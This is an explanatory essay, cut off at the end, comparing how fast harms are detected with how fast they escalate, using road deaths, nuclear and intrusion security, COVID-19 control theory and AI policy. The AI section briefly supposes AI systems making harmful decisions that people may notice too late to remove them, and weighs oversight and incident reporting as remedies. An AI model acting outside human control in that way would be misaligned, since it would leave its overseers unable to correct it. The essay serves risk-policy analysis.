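# Detection time and escalation time: when can a response catch up with a growing harm?

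## What is adaptive response, and why does its speed matter?

An adaptive response is action that people take after a harm has begun to show and adjust as they learn more. Examples include a government closing schools during an epidemic and a central bank lending to struggling banks after a panic has started. An adaptive response doesn't require people to predict the harm, which is a great advantage because many harms come as a surprise. But the harm keeps growing while people notice it, argue over it and act. An adaptive response can therefore work only if people notice and act before the harm becomes unbearable or irreversible.

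Road safety is an example of a slow but fairly successful adaptive response. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an online essay about preparing society for AI, road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles during the twentieth century. Complaints about car safety peaked in 1965. Seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags made crashes less deadly, while speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving changed how people drove. Deaths fell from around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing.

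The onset of a harm is the moment it begins, whether or not anyone notices. For road deaths, that was when the first people died, at the start of motoring. Detection time runs from onset until someone able to act recognises the harm. That point is hard to date for road deaths, because anybody could see a crash, but it took far longer for people to see crashes as a problem that carmakers and governments could do something about. The year 1965 marks only the height of the complaints. Response time runs from detection until countermeasures take effect, including the time people need to decide. The total lag is detection time plus response time, and for road deaths it came to several decades however one dates the steps.

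To prevent an outcome, the total lag of a response must be shorter than the escalation time, which runs from onset to the point of no return if nobody intervenes. The point of no return is the state after which the available responses can no longer prevent the outcome, so it depends on which outcome is meant. Seatbelts would have lowered the yearly toll of road deaths in 1930, and they still lowered it decades later, so the toll had no point of no return, even though the response came too late for each person who died. A great many people died because of the delay. Few of the harms that worry people most can still be reduced after so long a wait.

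Detection can also fail when the signals are in plain view. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that about 32 minutes into the accident, sensors showed water leaving the core at temperatures above 700°F, the top of their range, and the operators attributed the readings to broken instruments. About six minutes later, they switched off pumps that had been draining the reactor building for nearly half an hour, without asking where all the water was coming from. The instruments had registered the accident, but the detection time was still running because the people who could act on it had not recognised it.

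### Doubling time

Road deaths rose roughly in step with traffic. Many other harms grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. This happens when a harm produces more of itself, as when a sick person infects others or a computer worm uses each infected machine to reach more. The time such a harm takes to double is called its doubling time.

Suppose that 100 people are ill and that the number doubles every three days. There are 200 after three days, 400 after six days, and 102,400 after thirty days, or ten doublings. If the number rose by 100 every three days instead, it would be 1,100 after thirty days.

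Now suppose that the hospitals can take about 100,000 patients, so that they fill up on the thirtieth day. Half the beds are still empty on the twenty-seventh day, and seven-eighths are empty on the twenty-first. If an official raises the alarm when patients occupy only one bed in a hundred, just under seven doublings remain, or about twenty days. If the doubling time were three hours, the same alarm would leave about twenty hours. People who notice a harm can infer little from its size about how long they have, unless they also know how fast it doubles.

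Earlier detection gives responders less extra time than one might hope. Catching the outbreak when it is half as large gives doctors one more doubling time, here three days. To gain thirty days, they would have to catch it at about a thousandth of the size. A week's delay lets the number of patients grow about fivefold. Growth eventually slows as an epidemic runs short of people to infect or a worm runs short of machines, but the harm may do intolerable damage well before then.

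### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of waiting for a harm to appear before responding, despite the damage that waiting can do. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies, which it defines in the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*. Anticipation is control by a central mind, which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to learn to bounce back. A drug industry that can invent new medicines for new diseases has this capacity.

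Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, mainly because of uncertainty. People who try to prevent every danger will mostly guess wrong, and they will miss benefits they would otherwise have discovered. The sociologist James Short lays out the rest of the argument in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), his review of the book. Safety and harm come mixed together in the same objects and activities, so banning something harmful often removes some safety too. A system also needs its parts to take risks, because if they never face danger, the whole system loses the ability to adapt to new dangers. Wildavsky therefore wanted decentralised trial and error, and he mocked the alternative as "trial without error".

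Wildavsky considered resilience the inferior strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then act accordingly. If they can predict the danger but do not know the remedy, or the reverse, he still leaned towards resilience. On 1 April 1979, four days after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*.

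Short accepted much of this but thought the conclusion went too far. He pointed out that many hazards come to light only because scientists study them and somebody monitors experience carefully. He doubted that the extensive monitoring of public health would exist if governments had kept to the modest anticipatory role that Wildavsky gave them. His objection matters for detection time because monitoring has to be funded before the harm appears. Even a society that plans to rely on bouncing back must therefore decide in advance what to watch.

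Wildavsky's conditions also leave out how fast a danger develops, because they concern only what the would-be anticipator knows. His claim that people who fail at anticipation can always resort to resilience is too strong. Trial and error suits slow changes, errors that people can detect quickly, and consequences that they can repair without undue hardship. If any of these is missing, resilience may no longer be possible when people need it.

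### The same choice in AI policy

Writers on AI have since adopted Wildavsky's term, with a slightly different meaning. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, define resilience at its simplest as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They give the example of a storm that hits a local electricity network, where resilience depends on how few households lose power and how fast the company restores it. In their account, people can plan resilience measures beforehand but use them only after harm has occurred. Their examples include monitoring programmes, redundant systems, stockpiles and "kill switches" that disable a harmful technology.

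Marchant and Stevens concede that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible, and they include experiments that make flu viruses more contagious in that category. They assign AI to resilience because they consider the danger of a superintelligent system too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the technology's benefits. That judgement, made in 2017, is partly about time. If the danger were close and fast, their reasoning about the flu virus would favour precaution for AI too.

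In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) adopt and broaden this definition. They use "resilience" to mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does, and also making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful AI model. Their resilience measures include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions considerable time to adjust.

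Nonproliferation is the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. In AI, it includes export controls on hardware, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation as unenforceable and brittle, though people who fear uncontrollable AI disagree. A control that keeps a capability from people who would misuse it prevents the harm they would have done, so adaptive response isn't needed for that harm. Once the control fails, the response has to catch up with the harm as it grows.

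### Where a response can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to an AI harm into five steps where society can intervene: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Interventions at the first two steps, such as nonproliferation, change what AI systems can do or who can get them. The paper focuses more on what people can do after those steps, which it calls adaptation. They can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its consequences.

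The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages that target particular people, to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some of these attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot suspicious messages, and by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. If the thief still gets in and sells what he finds to a foreign state, false documents planted among the real ones will reduce the damage. These are a remedy in the paper's sense, even though the company has to prepare them long in advance.

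Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to larger threats. They make no claim about how likely these threats are or how well each measure would work.

| | Election manipulation | Cyberattack on vital infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Criminalise interference; check that social media users are human | Agree internationally on prosecuting attackers; detect intrusions better | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions |
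| Defend | Teach the public to judge AI-made content; trace where media come from | Use AI to find and patch weaknesses; share information about threats | Require human oversight; audit decisions |
| Remedy | Investigate openly; in extreme cases rerun the election | Keep backup systems; plan rapid repairs; compensate victims | Strip harmful AI systems of their roles; share incident reports |

Some of these measures work without anyone detecting the harm as it happens. A weakness that engineers have already patched stays closed even to an attacker nobody has noticed. Similarly, society took decades to respond to road deaths, but once cars had crumple zones, the zones protected people within a fraction of a second in each crash, without anyone having to recognise the danger. Preparation of this kind is a large part of resilience, and slow detection does not make it less effective.

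Other responses in the table depend heavily on timing. Rerunning an election helps only if investigators establish the manipulation before the false winner does something a new vote cannot undo. Similarly, people must notice that a harmful AI system is making bad decisions while they still have the power to remove it from its role. They may be slow to notice, since Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's part in causing a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than tobacco's. Even with tobacco, it took decades to introduce measures after the damage was widely understood.

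They describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. Resilience, which they define more narrowly, is a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. They note that AI may create problems faster than institutions can implement solutions, which would matter most where a harm does permanent damage even if it runs unchecked only briefly. Responding only after harm appears, as part of resilience does, therefore depends on having enough time left to act. Which of the harms that AI might cause, if any, would leave that much time?

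## How can detection time be compared with escalation time?

Burglary is a simple case to start from, because it has a clear beginning and the burglar is in a hurry. The security consultant Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied the thinking behind burglar alarms to computer networks. His rule is:

P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds out, D is how long defenders take to detect the attack, and R is how long they take to react. P corresponds to escalation time, and D + R to the total lag.

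Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. A thief can break the window with one hammer blow, so P is zero. Sensors detect the break within a second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who take 20 seconds to check the call and another 20 to send a car. The car needs at least a minute to arrive. R is therefore 120 seconds at best, and robbers allow themselves no longer than that. The shop fails the test by 121 seconds, which Schwartau calls its exposure time. The owner can't prevent the robbery, but she can work out how much jewellery a thief could take in two minutes, and an insurer can put a price on it.

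Schwartau sets P at zero for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long a firewall will resist a new attack, whereas a vault maker can time how long a torch takes to cut through the door. He wrote in Times Higher Education that faster detection and reaction let defenders rely less on protection they can't measure. In his example, software detects an intruder in ten seconds. A warning then takes two minutes to reach the person on duty, who needs five minutes to get to where he can act and two more to fix the problem. The intruder has free access for 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and instant detection would cut that by only ten seconds. Schwartau admits that his figures favor the defenders. In some cases notification alone took 64 hours, from five o'clock on a Friday to nine on a Monday.

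### Only the delay after the alarm counts

Schwartau's rule gives the wrong answer if people take D to be the speed of the sensor, because D has to be counted from the start of the attack. Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to break through a wall, a sensor in the room behind it reacts within a second, and guards arrive five minutes after an alarm. The sensor has nothing to react to until the intruder is through the wall, so D is ten minutes and one second, and the guards arrive about five minutes after the wall has failed. If D were taken to be one second, the room would seem safe, because ten minutes is more than five minutes and one second.

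Designers of security for nuclear sites start the clock at the alarm. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), only the delay after first detection helps the guards. An alarm is timely if the guards can intervene in less time than the intruder still needs to finish. Aragon calls this the principle of timely detection in *Physical Protection System Design* (2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's route where an alarm would still be timely.

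A US defence standard, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives sample times for an intrusion. The intruder takes 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence, one to two minutes to break the outer door, two to four minutes to break a hardened inner door, and three minutes to do his work inside. The midpoints of the ranges, plus the three minutes inside and a minute for crossing open ground, add up to the standard's total of 8 minutes and 39 seconds.

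Suppose the guards need five minutes to respond to an alarm. If a sensor on the outer door goes off when the intruder opens it, he still needs six minutes to finish, so the guards arrive with a minute to spare. A sensor on the inner door leaves them three minutes, so they arrive two minutes too late. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point. If the site's only alarm were on the inner door, a stronger outer door wouldn't help the guards, because it would delay the intruder before the alarm went off.

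Sensors also miss things, so the IAEA calculates the probability that guards interrupt the intruder:

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the chances that each timely sensor detects the intruder. If the fence sensor catches half of all intruders and the outer door sensor catches 80 per cent, the chance of timely detection is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90 per cent, provided the sensors miss intruders independently. A perfect motion sensor in the inner room wouldn't raise this figure, because it goes off too late. The IAEA repeats the calculation for every route to the target and judges the site by the worst one. It then multiplies that route's result by the chance that the guards defeat the intruder once they arrive.

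Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, come to a related conclusion about computers. In their game-theoretic model, an attacker strikes at regular intervals and a defender inspects the system at regular intervals. The defender can't see an attack in progress, so all the protection time has passed before he can detect anything. If he inspects often enough, the share of time for which he controls the system is:

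1 − (½ × inspection interval + detection time + reaction time) / attack interval

Protection time does not appear in this formula, but it matters a great deal if the defender inspects much less often than the attacker strikes. The attacker then soon retakes the system and keeps it until the next inspection, so longer protection still helps the defender, but faster detection and reaction do not.

### The time left to stop a growing harm

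In an epidemic, the remaining delay is the time that the harm takes to grow. Let Hd be the size of the harm when people notice it, Hc the size at which it becomes irreversible, and Td its doubling time. After a time t, the harm has grown to Hd × 2^(t/Td). It reaches Hc when 2^(t/Td) equals Hc/Hd. Taking the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings, gives:

time left = Td × log₂(Hc/Hd)

If a harm has size H₀ at onset and doubles every Td, the detection time is Td × log₂(Hd/H₀) and the escalation time is Td × log₂(Hc/H₀), where Hd is its size at detection and Hc is the critical size. Subtracting the detection time from the escalation time leaves Td × log₂(Hc/Hd), and the response time must be shorter than this. This is equivalent to requiring that the total lag, detection time plus response time, be shorter than the escalation time. The formula assumes that the response stops the growth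 once it takes effect; steering a harm by repeated adjustment has further limits.

For a harm noticed at a hundredth of its critical size, like the outbreak in the earlier hospital example, the formula gives log₂(100), or about 6.6, doubling times.

| Doubling time | Time left at a hundredth of the critical size | Extra time if detection is ten times as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 56 seconds | 28 seconds |
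| 3 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

Noticing a harm at a tenth of the size always gives responders 3.3 more doubling times, since log₂(10) is 3.3. With a three-day doubling time, that is ten days, in which a government could close schools. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, as a fast computer worm might have, it is 28 seconds, and Schwartau's staff needed nine minutes to react. If the worm can't be stopped once it has infected 100,000 machines, even a sensor that detected the first infection would leave only 16.6 doublings, or 2 minutes and 21 seconds. Better detection alone is therefore not enough, and these defenders have to react faster or slow the worm down. Halving the speed of growth doubles the time left. For a harm noticed at a hundredth of its critical size, this adds as much time as making detection a hundred times more sensitive.

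Responders can also be wrong about how fast the harm is growing. Early published research on COVID-19 mostly gave doubling times of five to seven days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) found that confirmed cases in European countries had doubled about every three days (range 2.2 to 4.3) before strong restrictions. An official who saw one hospital bed in a hundred occupied and assumed a doubling time of six days would have expected the hospitals to fill in 40 days, but they would have filled in 20. If she had got the doubling time right but counted only half the patients, her estimate would have been off by three days.

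A large undercount distorts Hd. If doctors record one case in ten and officials take the recorded cases for the whole epidemic, the officials overestimate the time left by 3.3 doublings. Pellis and colleagues point out that the measured doubling time stays accurate if the share of missed cases is constant, because recorded cases then grow at the same rate as real ones.

### The cost of waiting

The same growth equation gives the price of delay. Waiting w days multiplies the harm by 2^(w/Td).

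In Britain's first national measure against COVID-19, for example, the government told people with symptoms to isolate at home from 13 March 2020. Pellis and colleagues found that recorded cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold, as the formula predicts for three doublings. People fell ill some days after they were infected. Most testing took place in hospitals, and those who needed hospital care arrived several days after falling ill. Many of the cases that appeared during those nine days were therefore people infected before the measure began.

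In the hospital example, with 100,000 beds and a three-day doubling time, demand grows eightfold during a nine-day lag. Responders therefore have to start a measure before patients fill 12,500 beds. If officials wait until half the beds are full, demand will reach 400,000 beds before the measure shows any effect.

Pellis and colleagues consider the growth rate and the delay more useful than R₀ for timing a response. R₀ is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune, and it doesn't measure how quickly those infections happen. One early study derived an R₀ of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, but an epidemic with the same R₀ could double about every 3.5 days if patients infected others sooner after catching the disease. Both epidemics would require the same reduction in transmission, but responders would have less than half as long to achieve it in the faster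 one.

The formula leaves out the damage done by responding to a false alarm, which was one of Wildavsky's main worries about acting early. Waiting is often sensible when a harm grows slowly. If the harm doubles every six months, it grows by less than 3 per cent in a week, and another week of study may well prevent a serious mistake. If it doubles every three days, it grows about fivefold in a week, and the evidence gathered in that time would have to be valuable enough to justify the increase.

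### What makes a harm irreversible?

The critical size Hc represents different things in different cases. For a hospital, it is the number of patients at which capacity runs out. People can raise that limit, and ten times as many beds would give a response the same extra 3.3 doubling times as detection ten times as sensitive. The hospital will also recover when demand falls, but too late for patients who died without treatment.

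A harm may instead become self-sustaining and continue even if people remove its original cause. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it further. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues apply a version of the time test to such changes in *Climate tipping points*. They define urgency as the reaction time divided by the time left to intervene, and write that "we have lost control" if this ratio is above one. They thought that the time left to prevent tipping might already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years.

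Cutting emissions would still slow the melting of the ice sheets even if it were too late to keep them from tipping. Lenton and colleagues report that the melting could take ten thousand years at 1.5°C of warming but less than a thousand above 2°C, so lower emissions would give coastal cities much longer to move. Their measure of emergency, which multiplies urgency by risk, is awkward to use because it rises without limit as the time left approaches zero. A very high score may therefore mean that prevention is no longer possible.

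When a harm destroys things that nobody can replace, such as manuscripts in a burning library, responders can save only what remains. The collection as a whole may have a point of no return, but the first manuscripts are lost long before then. Exposure time is therefore more informative than a single pass or fail. The same applies to stolen secrets, because a company can shut a thief out of its network but can't take back what he has already learned.

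Entrenched power is harder to fit into the formula, because the harm weakens the people who would respond to it. A politician who wins office by fraud may replace the judges who could have annulled the election. Each month in office makes him harder to remove, so the response time grows while the time left shrinks. His opponents would be too confident if they compared the time left with today's response time. They may lose their last chance to remove him well before he does anything most people would recognise as a catastrophe.

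### Harms that don't double steadily

If a harm grows by a fixed amount g each day, the time left is (Hc − Hd)/g. Suppose a factory leaks 1,000 litres of a chemical into a lake each day, and the lake's fish die when the total reaches 100,000 litres. An inspector who finds the leak at 1,000 litres has 99 days to stop it. Finding it at 100 litres would have given her less than one extra day, because she already has 99 of the 100 days. A day of delay adds 1,000 litres whether it comes early or late.

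Other harms grow in steps. An intruder crosses the fence and breaks the outer door, but steals nothing until he reaches the safe. Guards who waited for losses would always be late, so they watch his progress instead. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, describes a race between intruder and guards that begins when he triggers the first sensor. If a harm does all its damage in a single step, with no visible approach, responders have no chance to stop it in time.

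Growth can also speed up. Suppose a harm takes three days to double the first time, and each further doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Starting from a hundredth of the critical size, the harm reaches that size in about 15 days, whereas the formula for steady doubling gives about 20. Responders who measure the doubling time once, at the start, and rely on it will overestimate the time they have by about five days.

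### Why averages mislead

Early on Monday, 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva. Farhang and Grossklags use the case to introduce their model. Detection took almost no time because the hijacker announced himself. But the plane landed at 6:02, and the Swiss Air Force did not escort it because it did not operate before eight on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. The air force's average response time would have been of little use that morning, because it would have combined the hours when pilots were on duty with the hours when they were not.

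An average can make an unreliable response look adequate. Suppose responders have ten days left and their response takes either three days or fifteen, with equal probability. The average is nine days, which is within the limit, but they will be too late half the time.

Variation in response time also raises the expected damage when a harm grows exponentially, because slow responses add more damage than quick ones prevent. If the harm doubles every three days, a response that always takes nine days lets it grow eightfold. A response that is equally likely to take three days or fifteen lets it grow either twofold or 32-fold, an average of 17-fold.

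Discovery times for computer break-ins vary much more than this. Farhang and Grossklags examined a database of publicly disclosed breaches and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time. The mean was 198 days, but victims discovered 23 per cent of the attacks within 20 days and about a third within 60, while the slowest discovery took six years. If a breach became irreparable after 60 days, then judging by the mean, discovery would always come far too late, although about a third of the victims noticed in time. With a limit of 200 days, discovery would seem just fast enough, although more than a quarter of the victims took longer than that. Actual discovery times are probably longer, since the database can't include breaches that nobody has discovered.

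Only four of the recorded breaches have figures for both when the thieves first took data and when the victim discovered the attack. In all four, the thieves took data before the victim noticed. In one case they first took data after two days, and the victim noticed after fifteen; in another they took two months, and the victim took a year. Four cases are too few to establish a general rate, and Farhang and Grossklags judge the available timing data insufficient for robust conclusions.

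Their model treats protection, detection and reaction times as constants, though they acknowledge that letting these vary would be more realistic. Intrusions still vary in length, because an attack may succeed just before an inspection or just after one. Suppose the attacker strikes every 100 days, the defender inspects every 30, and detection and reaction together take five. The attacker holds the system for an average of 20 days per intrusion, so the defender controls it 80 per cent of the time. But individual intrusions last anywhere from 5 to 35 days. If stolen plans become useless to their owner once an intrusion has lasted 25 days, a third of the intrusions last too long. An attacker who learned the inspection schedule could time every attack to succeed just after an inspection and hold the system for the full 35 days each time.

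## When does delay make a growing harm uncontrollable?

If a single response ends the growth, it is enough to compare the total lag with the escalation time. Governments facing an epidemic often want something less drastic. They want to keep schools and shops open for as long as hospitals can cope, so they tighten the rules when cases rise and relax them when cases fall. This is steering, which means repeatedly adjusting measures to hold a growing harm near a chosen level. Epidemiologists call it mitigation, and they use suppression for one strong intervention meant to turn growth into decline. Delay makes both harder, but steering fails at much shorter delays than suppression does.

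A shower with a long pipe shows part of the problem. The water takes ten seconds to respond to the tap, so a bather who keeps turning up the heat while the water is still cold can scald himself. He can avoid this by waiting ten seconds after each turn, because the water settles at whatever temperature he has set. Waiting doesn't solve the problem in an epidemic, because the epidemic keeps growing while officials wait to see what their last decision did.

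Suppose officials will accept about 1,000 people being ill at any time. Cases double every three days without restrictions and halve every three days with them. The officials impose restrictions when their figures rise above 1,000 and lift them when the figures fall below it, but the figures are nine days old. By the time they read that 1,000 people are ill, the number has reached 8,000. They impose restrictions and cases start to fall, but they learn of the fall to 1,000 nine days late, when only 125 people are ill. They lift the restrictions, and cases climb back to 8,000. The number of people ill swings 64-fold every 36 days, even though the officials read the data correctly and follow their rule. If the figures were only one day old, the number would stay between about 790 and 1,260.

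These swings don't get any larger, because the restrictions halve the cases however many there are. Officials with weaker tools can lose control altogether.

### Diseases that spread before anyone looks ill

The oldest tool is to isolate people who fall ill. How well this works depends on how much they have already spread the disease. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) turned this into a test with two quantities. One is R₀, the number of people each patient infects at the start of an outbreak. The other is θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who haven't developed symptoms yet or never will.

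If doctors isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each patient infects R₀ × θ others on average. The outbreak dies out if this is below one, so isolation alone works when:

θ < 1/R₀

Halving the share of transmission that happens early helps as much as halving the disease's transmissibility. Fraser and colleagues used published studies to estimate both quantities for four infections.

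| Infection | R₀ | θ | Highest θ that perfect isolation can cope with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS (Hong Kong) | 2 to 4 | Below 11% | 25 to 50% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 10 to 25% |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30 to 50% | 5% at the top of the range |
| HIV (general population, sub-Saharan Africa) | 1 to 5 | Above 80% | 20% at the top of the range |

SARS easily meets the condition for control. The amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them before they were most infectious. With an R₀ of 4 and a θ of 11 per cent in the same model, isolation need only prevent about 84 per cent of the transmission that would otherwise follow symptoms.

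Isolation alone may not control smallpox, because a θ of 20 per cent is too high if R₀ is above 5. Fraser and colleagues found that health workers could still control it by also tracing and quarantining patients' contacts, though their calculation assumes that tracers find every contact immediately. Influenza is much harder to control, because even at the lowest estimate of θ, isolation alone fails if R₀ is above 3.3, and the illness is so short that tracers would have little time to find contacts.

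HIV is the most instructive of the four because it spreads slowly, which by the time-left formula should give people longer to respond. But people with HIV usually feel well for years before they develop AIDS, and they transmit the virus mostly during those years. Fraser and colleagues concluded that even if AIDS patients had stopped all risky behaviour and helped to trace their contacts, it would have done little to control the early pandemic. They did not consider tracing backwards to find who had infected each patient, which might have helped.

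Delay affects the test by raising θ. If patients wait two days after falling ill before going to hospital, θ includes the infections they cause in those two days, because isolation came too late to prevent them. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, delays became shorter, but delays of two days or more persisted. SARS could be controlled despite such delays, but influenza could not have been. The virus that causes COVID-19 resembles influenza in this respect because people without symptoms cause a substantial share of infections. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, consider this a key reason why the virus still circulates, while the SARS epidemic of 2002–2004 ended after about 800 deaths.

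The test assumes that people mix evenly, so everyone is equally likely to catch the disease. But a few superspreading events caused a large proportion of all SARS cases. The size of the outbreak therefore depended heavily on whether those few patients were isolated early, and a test based on averages can make an outbreak look easier or harder to control than it is.

### How fast must steering be?

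A government that adjusts restrictions for everyone doesn't need to find each patient. It needs to know how the epidemic is doing, and it learns this late. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, studied whether authorities could make these adjustments on the basis of daily test reports. He concluded that they can steer an epidemic robustly only if:

growth rate × delay < 0.156

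The growth rate here is the continuous rate per day, which is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in days. The delay runs from a change in the number of infections to the effect of officials' response to it. Dividing 0.156 by 0.693 shows that the delay must be less than about 0.225 of a doubling time, or about 16 hours if cases double every three days.

The epidemic grows by about 17 per cent during those 16 hours, so officials can control it well only if the situation has barely changed by the time their decisions take effect. In the first months of COVID-19 it had changed a great deal, because recorded British cases took about nine days to respond to the first national measure, roughly 13 times the 16-hour limit.

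"Robustly" means that the steering still works when officials are somewhat wrong about how fast the disease spreads or how well a measure works. With a longer delay, they might still succeed in theory, but only if they knew these things more precisely than anyone does in the first months of an epidemic.

Pates, Ferragut and colleagues (2022), in *Respect the Unstable*, arrived at a similar limit by proving a theorem. They looked at how much a feedback loop magnifies disturbances from outside, such as a few infectious people whom nobody has identified. In the worst case, the factor is at least:

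2^(delay / doubling time)

The loop's worst-case magnification of disturbances is at least the factor by which the harm grows during the delay. Engineers usually want this magnification to stay below a limit between 1.2 and 2. A limit of 1.2 allows a delay of about a quarter of a doubling time, close to Casella's figure, while a limit of 2 allows one full doubling time. Pates and colleagues favour the stricter limit for epidemics because so much about them is uncertain. If cases double every three days, a nine-day delay fails both limits, since the loop would magnify some disturbances at least eightfold.

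The theorem holds for a wide class of models, which matters because epidemiologists disagree about which one is right. Strictly, it applies only to linear models, in which doubling the number of infections doubles everything that follows from them. Such models describe an epidemic's early weeks fairly well but do poorly later, when many people are immune. Pates and colleagues argue that the limit also applies to more realistic nonlinear models, because the worst case for the full system is always at least as bad as the worst case for its linear approximation.

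They also work through an example in which health workers test, trace and isolate 80 per cent of infectious people after a fixed delay. The disease has an R₀ of 3, patients recover after ten days on average, and cases double about every three and a half days. The reproduction number under this policy, meaning the average number of people whom each patient still infects, is:

R = R₀ × (1 − α × e^(−delay / 10))

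Here α is the share of cases that the tracers reach, and the exponential term accounts for patients who recover before the tracers get to them.

| Delay before isolation | People infected by each patient |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 0.83 |
| 2 days | 1.03 |
| 5 days | 1.54 |

The outbreak dies out only if the delay is below 1.8 days. In the simulation by Pates and colleagues, a two-day delay let the outbreak grow about tenfold before it came under control, and with a five-day delay the epidemic looked much as it would have without tracing. If the tracers reach fewer than two-thirds of cases, the outbreak grows even with no delay. This is another form of Fraser and colleagues' test, because with an R₀ of 3 the policy must prevent two-thirds of transmission.

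Variation in the delay helps a little in this model, although it raised the expected damage of a slow response in the earlier examples. If the tracers reached everybody after exactly the same time, they would have to do it within about four days, but if they reach people at random times, an average of five days is enough. A patient found late can infect only so many people before he recovers, so finding some patients early prevents more infections than finding others late adds. Variation doesn't help in this way when a harm grows without such a limit.

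The slower cases grow, the longer the lag a government can tolerate, in direct proportion. On Casella's rule, a government with a nine-day lag could steer robustly only if cases took at least 40 days to double. It might slow growth that much by keeping some restrictions in place permanently and adjusting only the rest. This is more burdensome than lifting everything whenever cases fall, but it gives the government weeks to notice a small misjudgement.

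### Why suppression can work after a long delay

The 16-hour limit applies to steering an epidemic, where a government must match its measures to the current number of cases. A government that notices an epidemic later can still suppress it with measures strong enough to make cases fall however many there are, and it can keep them in place while the delayed figures come in.

Recorded cases overshoot, rising for a while after even an effective lockdown begins. Casella reports that active cases peaked at about 8 times their level at lockdown in Italy and about 10 times in France, which is a little over three doublings. These figures don't measure the deaths caused by waiting. As in the earlier hospital example, a government that expects a tenfold overshoot has to act while most beds are empty to avoid running out, and many people will think it has overreacted.

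Officials who don't understand the delay may also misjudge the lockdown itself, because cases are still rising after a week of strict measures. If they conclude that the measures have failed, they may abandon a policy that was working. Adding more measures instead would do less harm, but they may never learn which ones made a difference.

Suppression also doesn't last. If enough people can still catch the disease when the government lifts the restrictions, it will grow again and need steering again. Steering is easier while cases are few, though, because tracers can promptly investigate a few dozen cases but not thousands. According to Pates and colleagues, Uruguay used testing, tracing and isolation to keep active COVID-19 infections in the hundreds at most for several months, in a population of about 3.5 million.

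An overshoot is worse where the harm has a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system slides into a different state by itself. It may still be survivable. Just past the threshold, the slide begins slowly, and if people remove the pressure soon enough the system can return to where it was. The simplest mathematical model of a tipping point has the equation:

dx/dt = x² + m

Here x is the state of the system and m is the outside pressure on it, measured from the threshold. When m is negative, the system has a stable resting place. When m is positive, it has none, and x eventually runs away. Now let the pressure rise above the threshold and come back down along a parabola, reaching a peak of h and staying above the threshold for a time t. Solving the equation shows that the system recovers if:

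h × t² < 4

The units depend on how fast the system reacts, but in any units, an overshoot four times as high must be half as long for the system to survive. For example, if a system can survive a small overshoot above its threshold for at most 20 years, it can survive one four times as high for at most ten.

The threshold is therefore not always the point of no return. For something as slow as the Greenland ice sheet, the point of no return may come long after the threshold, so a response between the two may still be in time. But responding after the threshold works only if people can control the pressure and do reduce it. In an epidemic, the infections themselves drive the growth, so removing the original cause doesn't stop it. The model also describes only what happens near the threshold, and people who plan a brief overshoot need to know roughly where the threshold is.

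### Why the reproduction number is not enough

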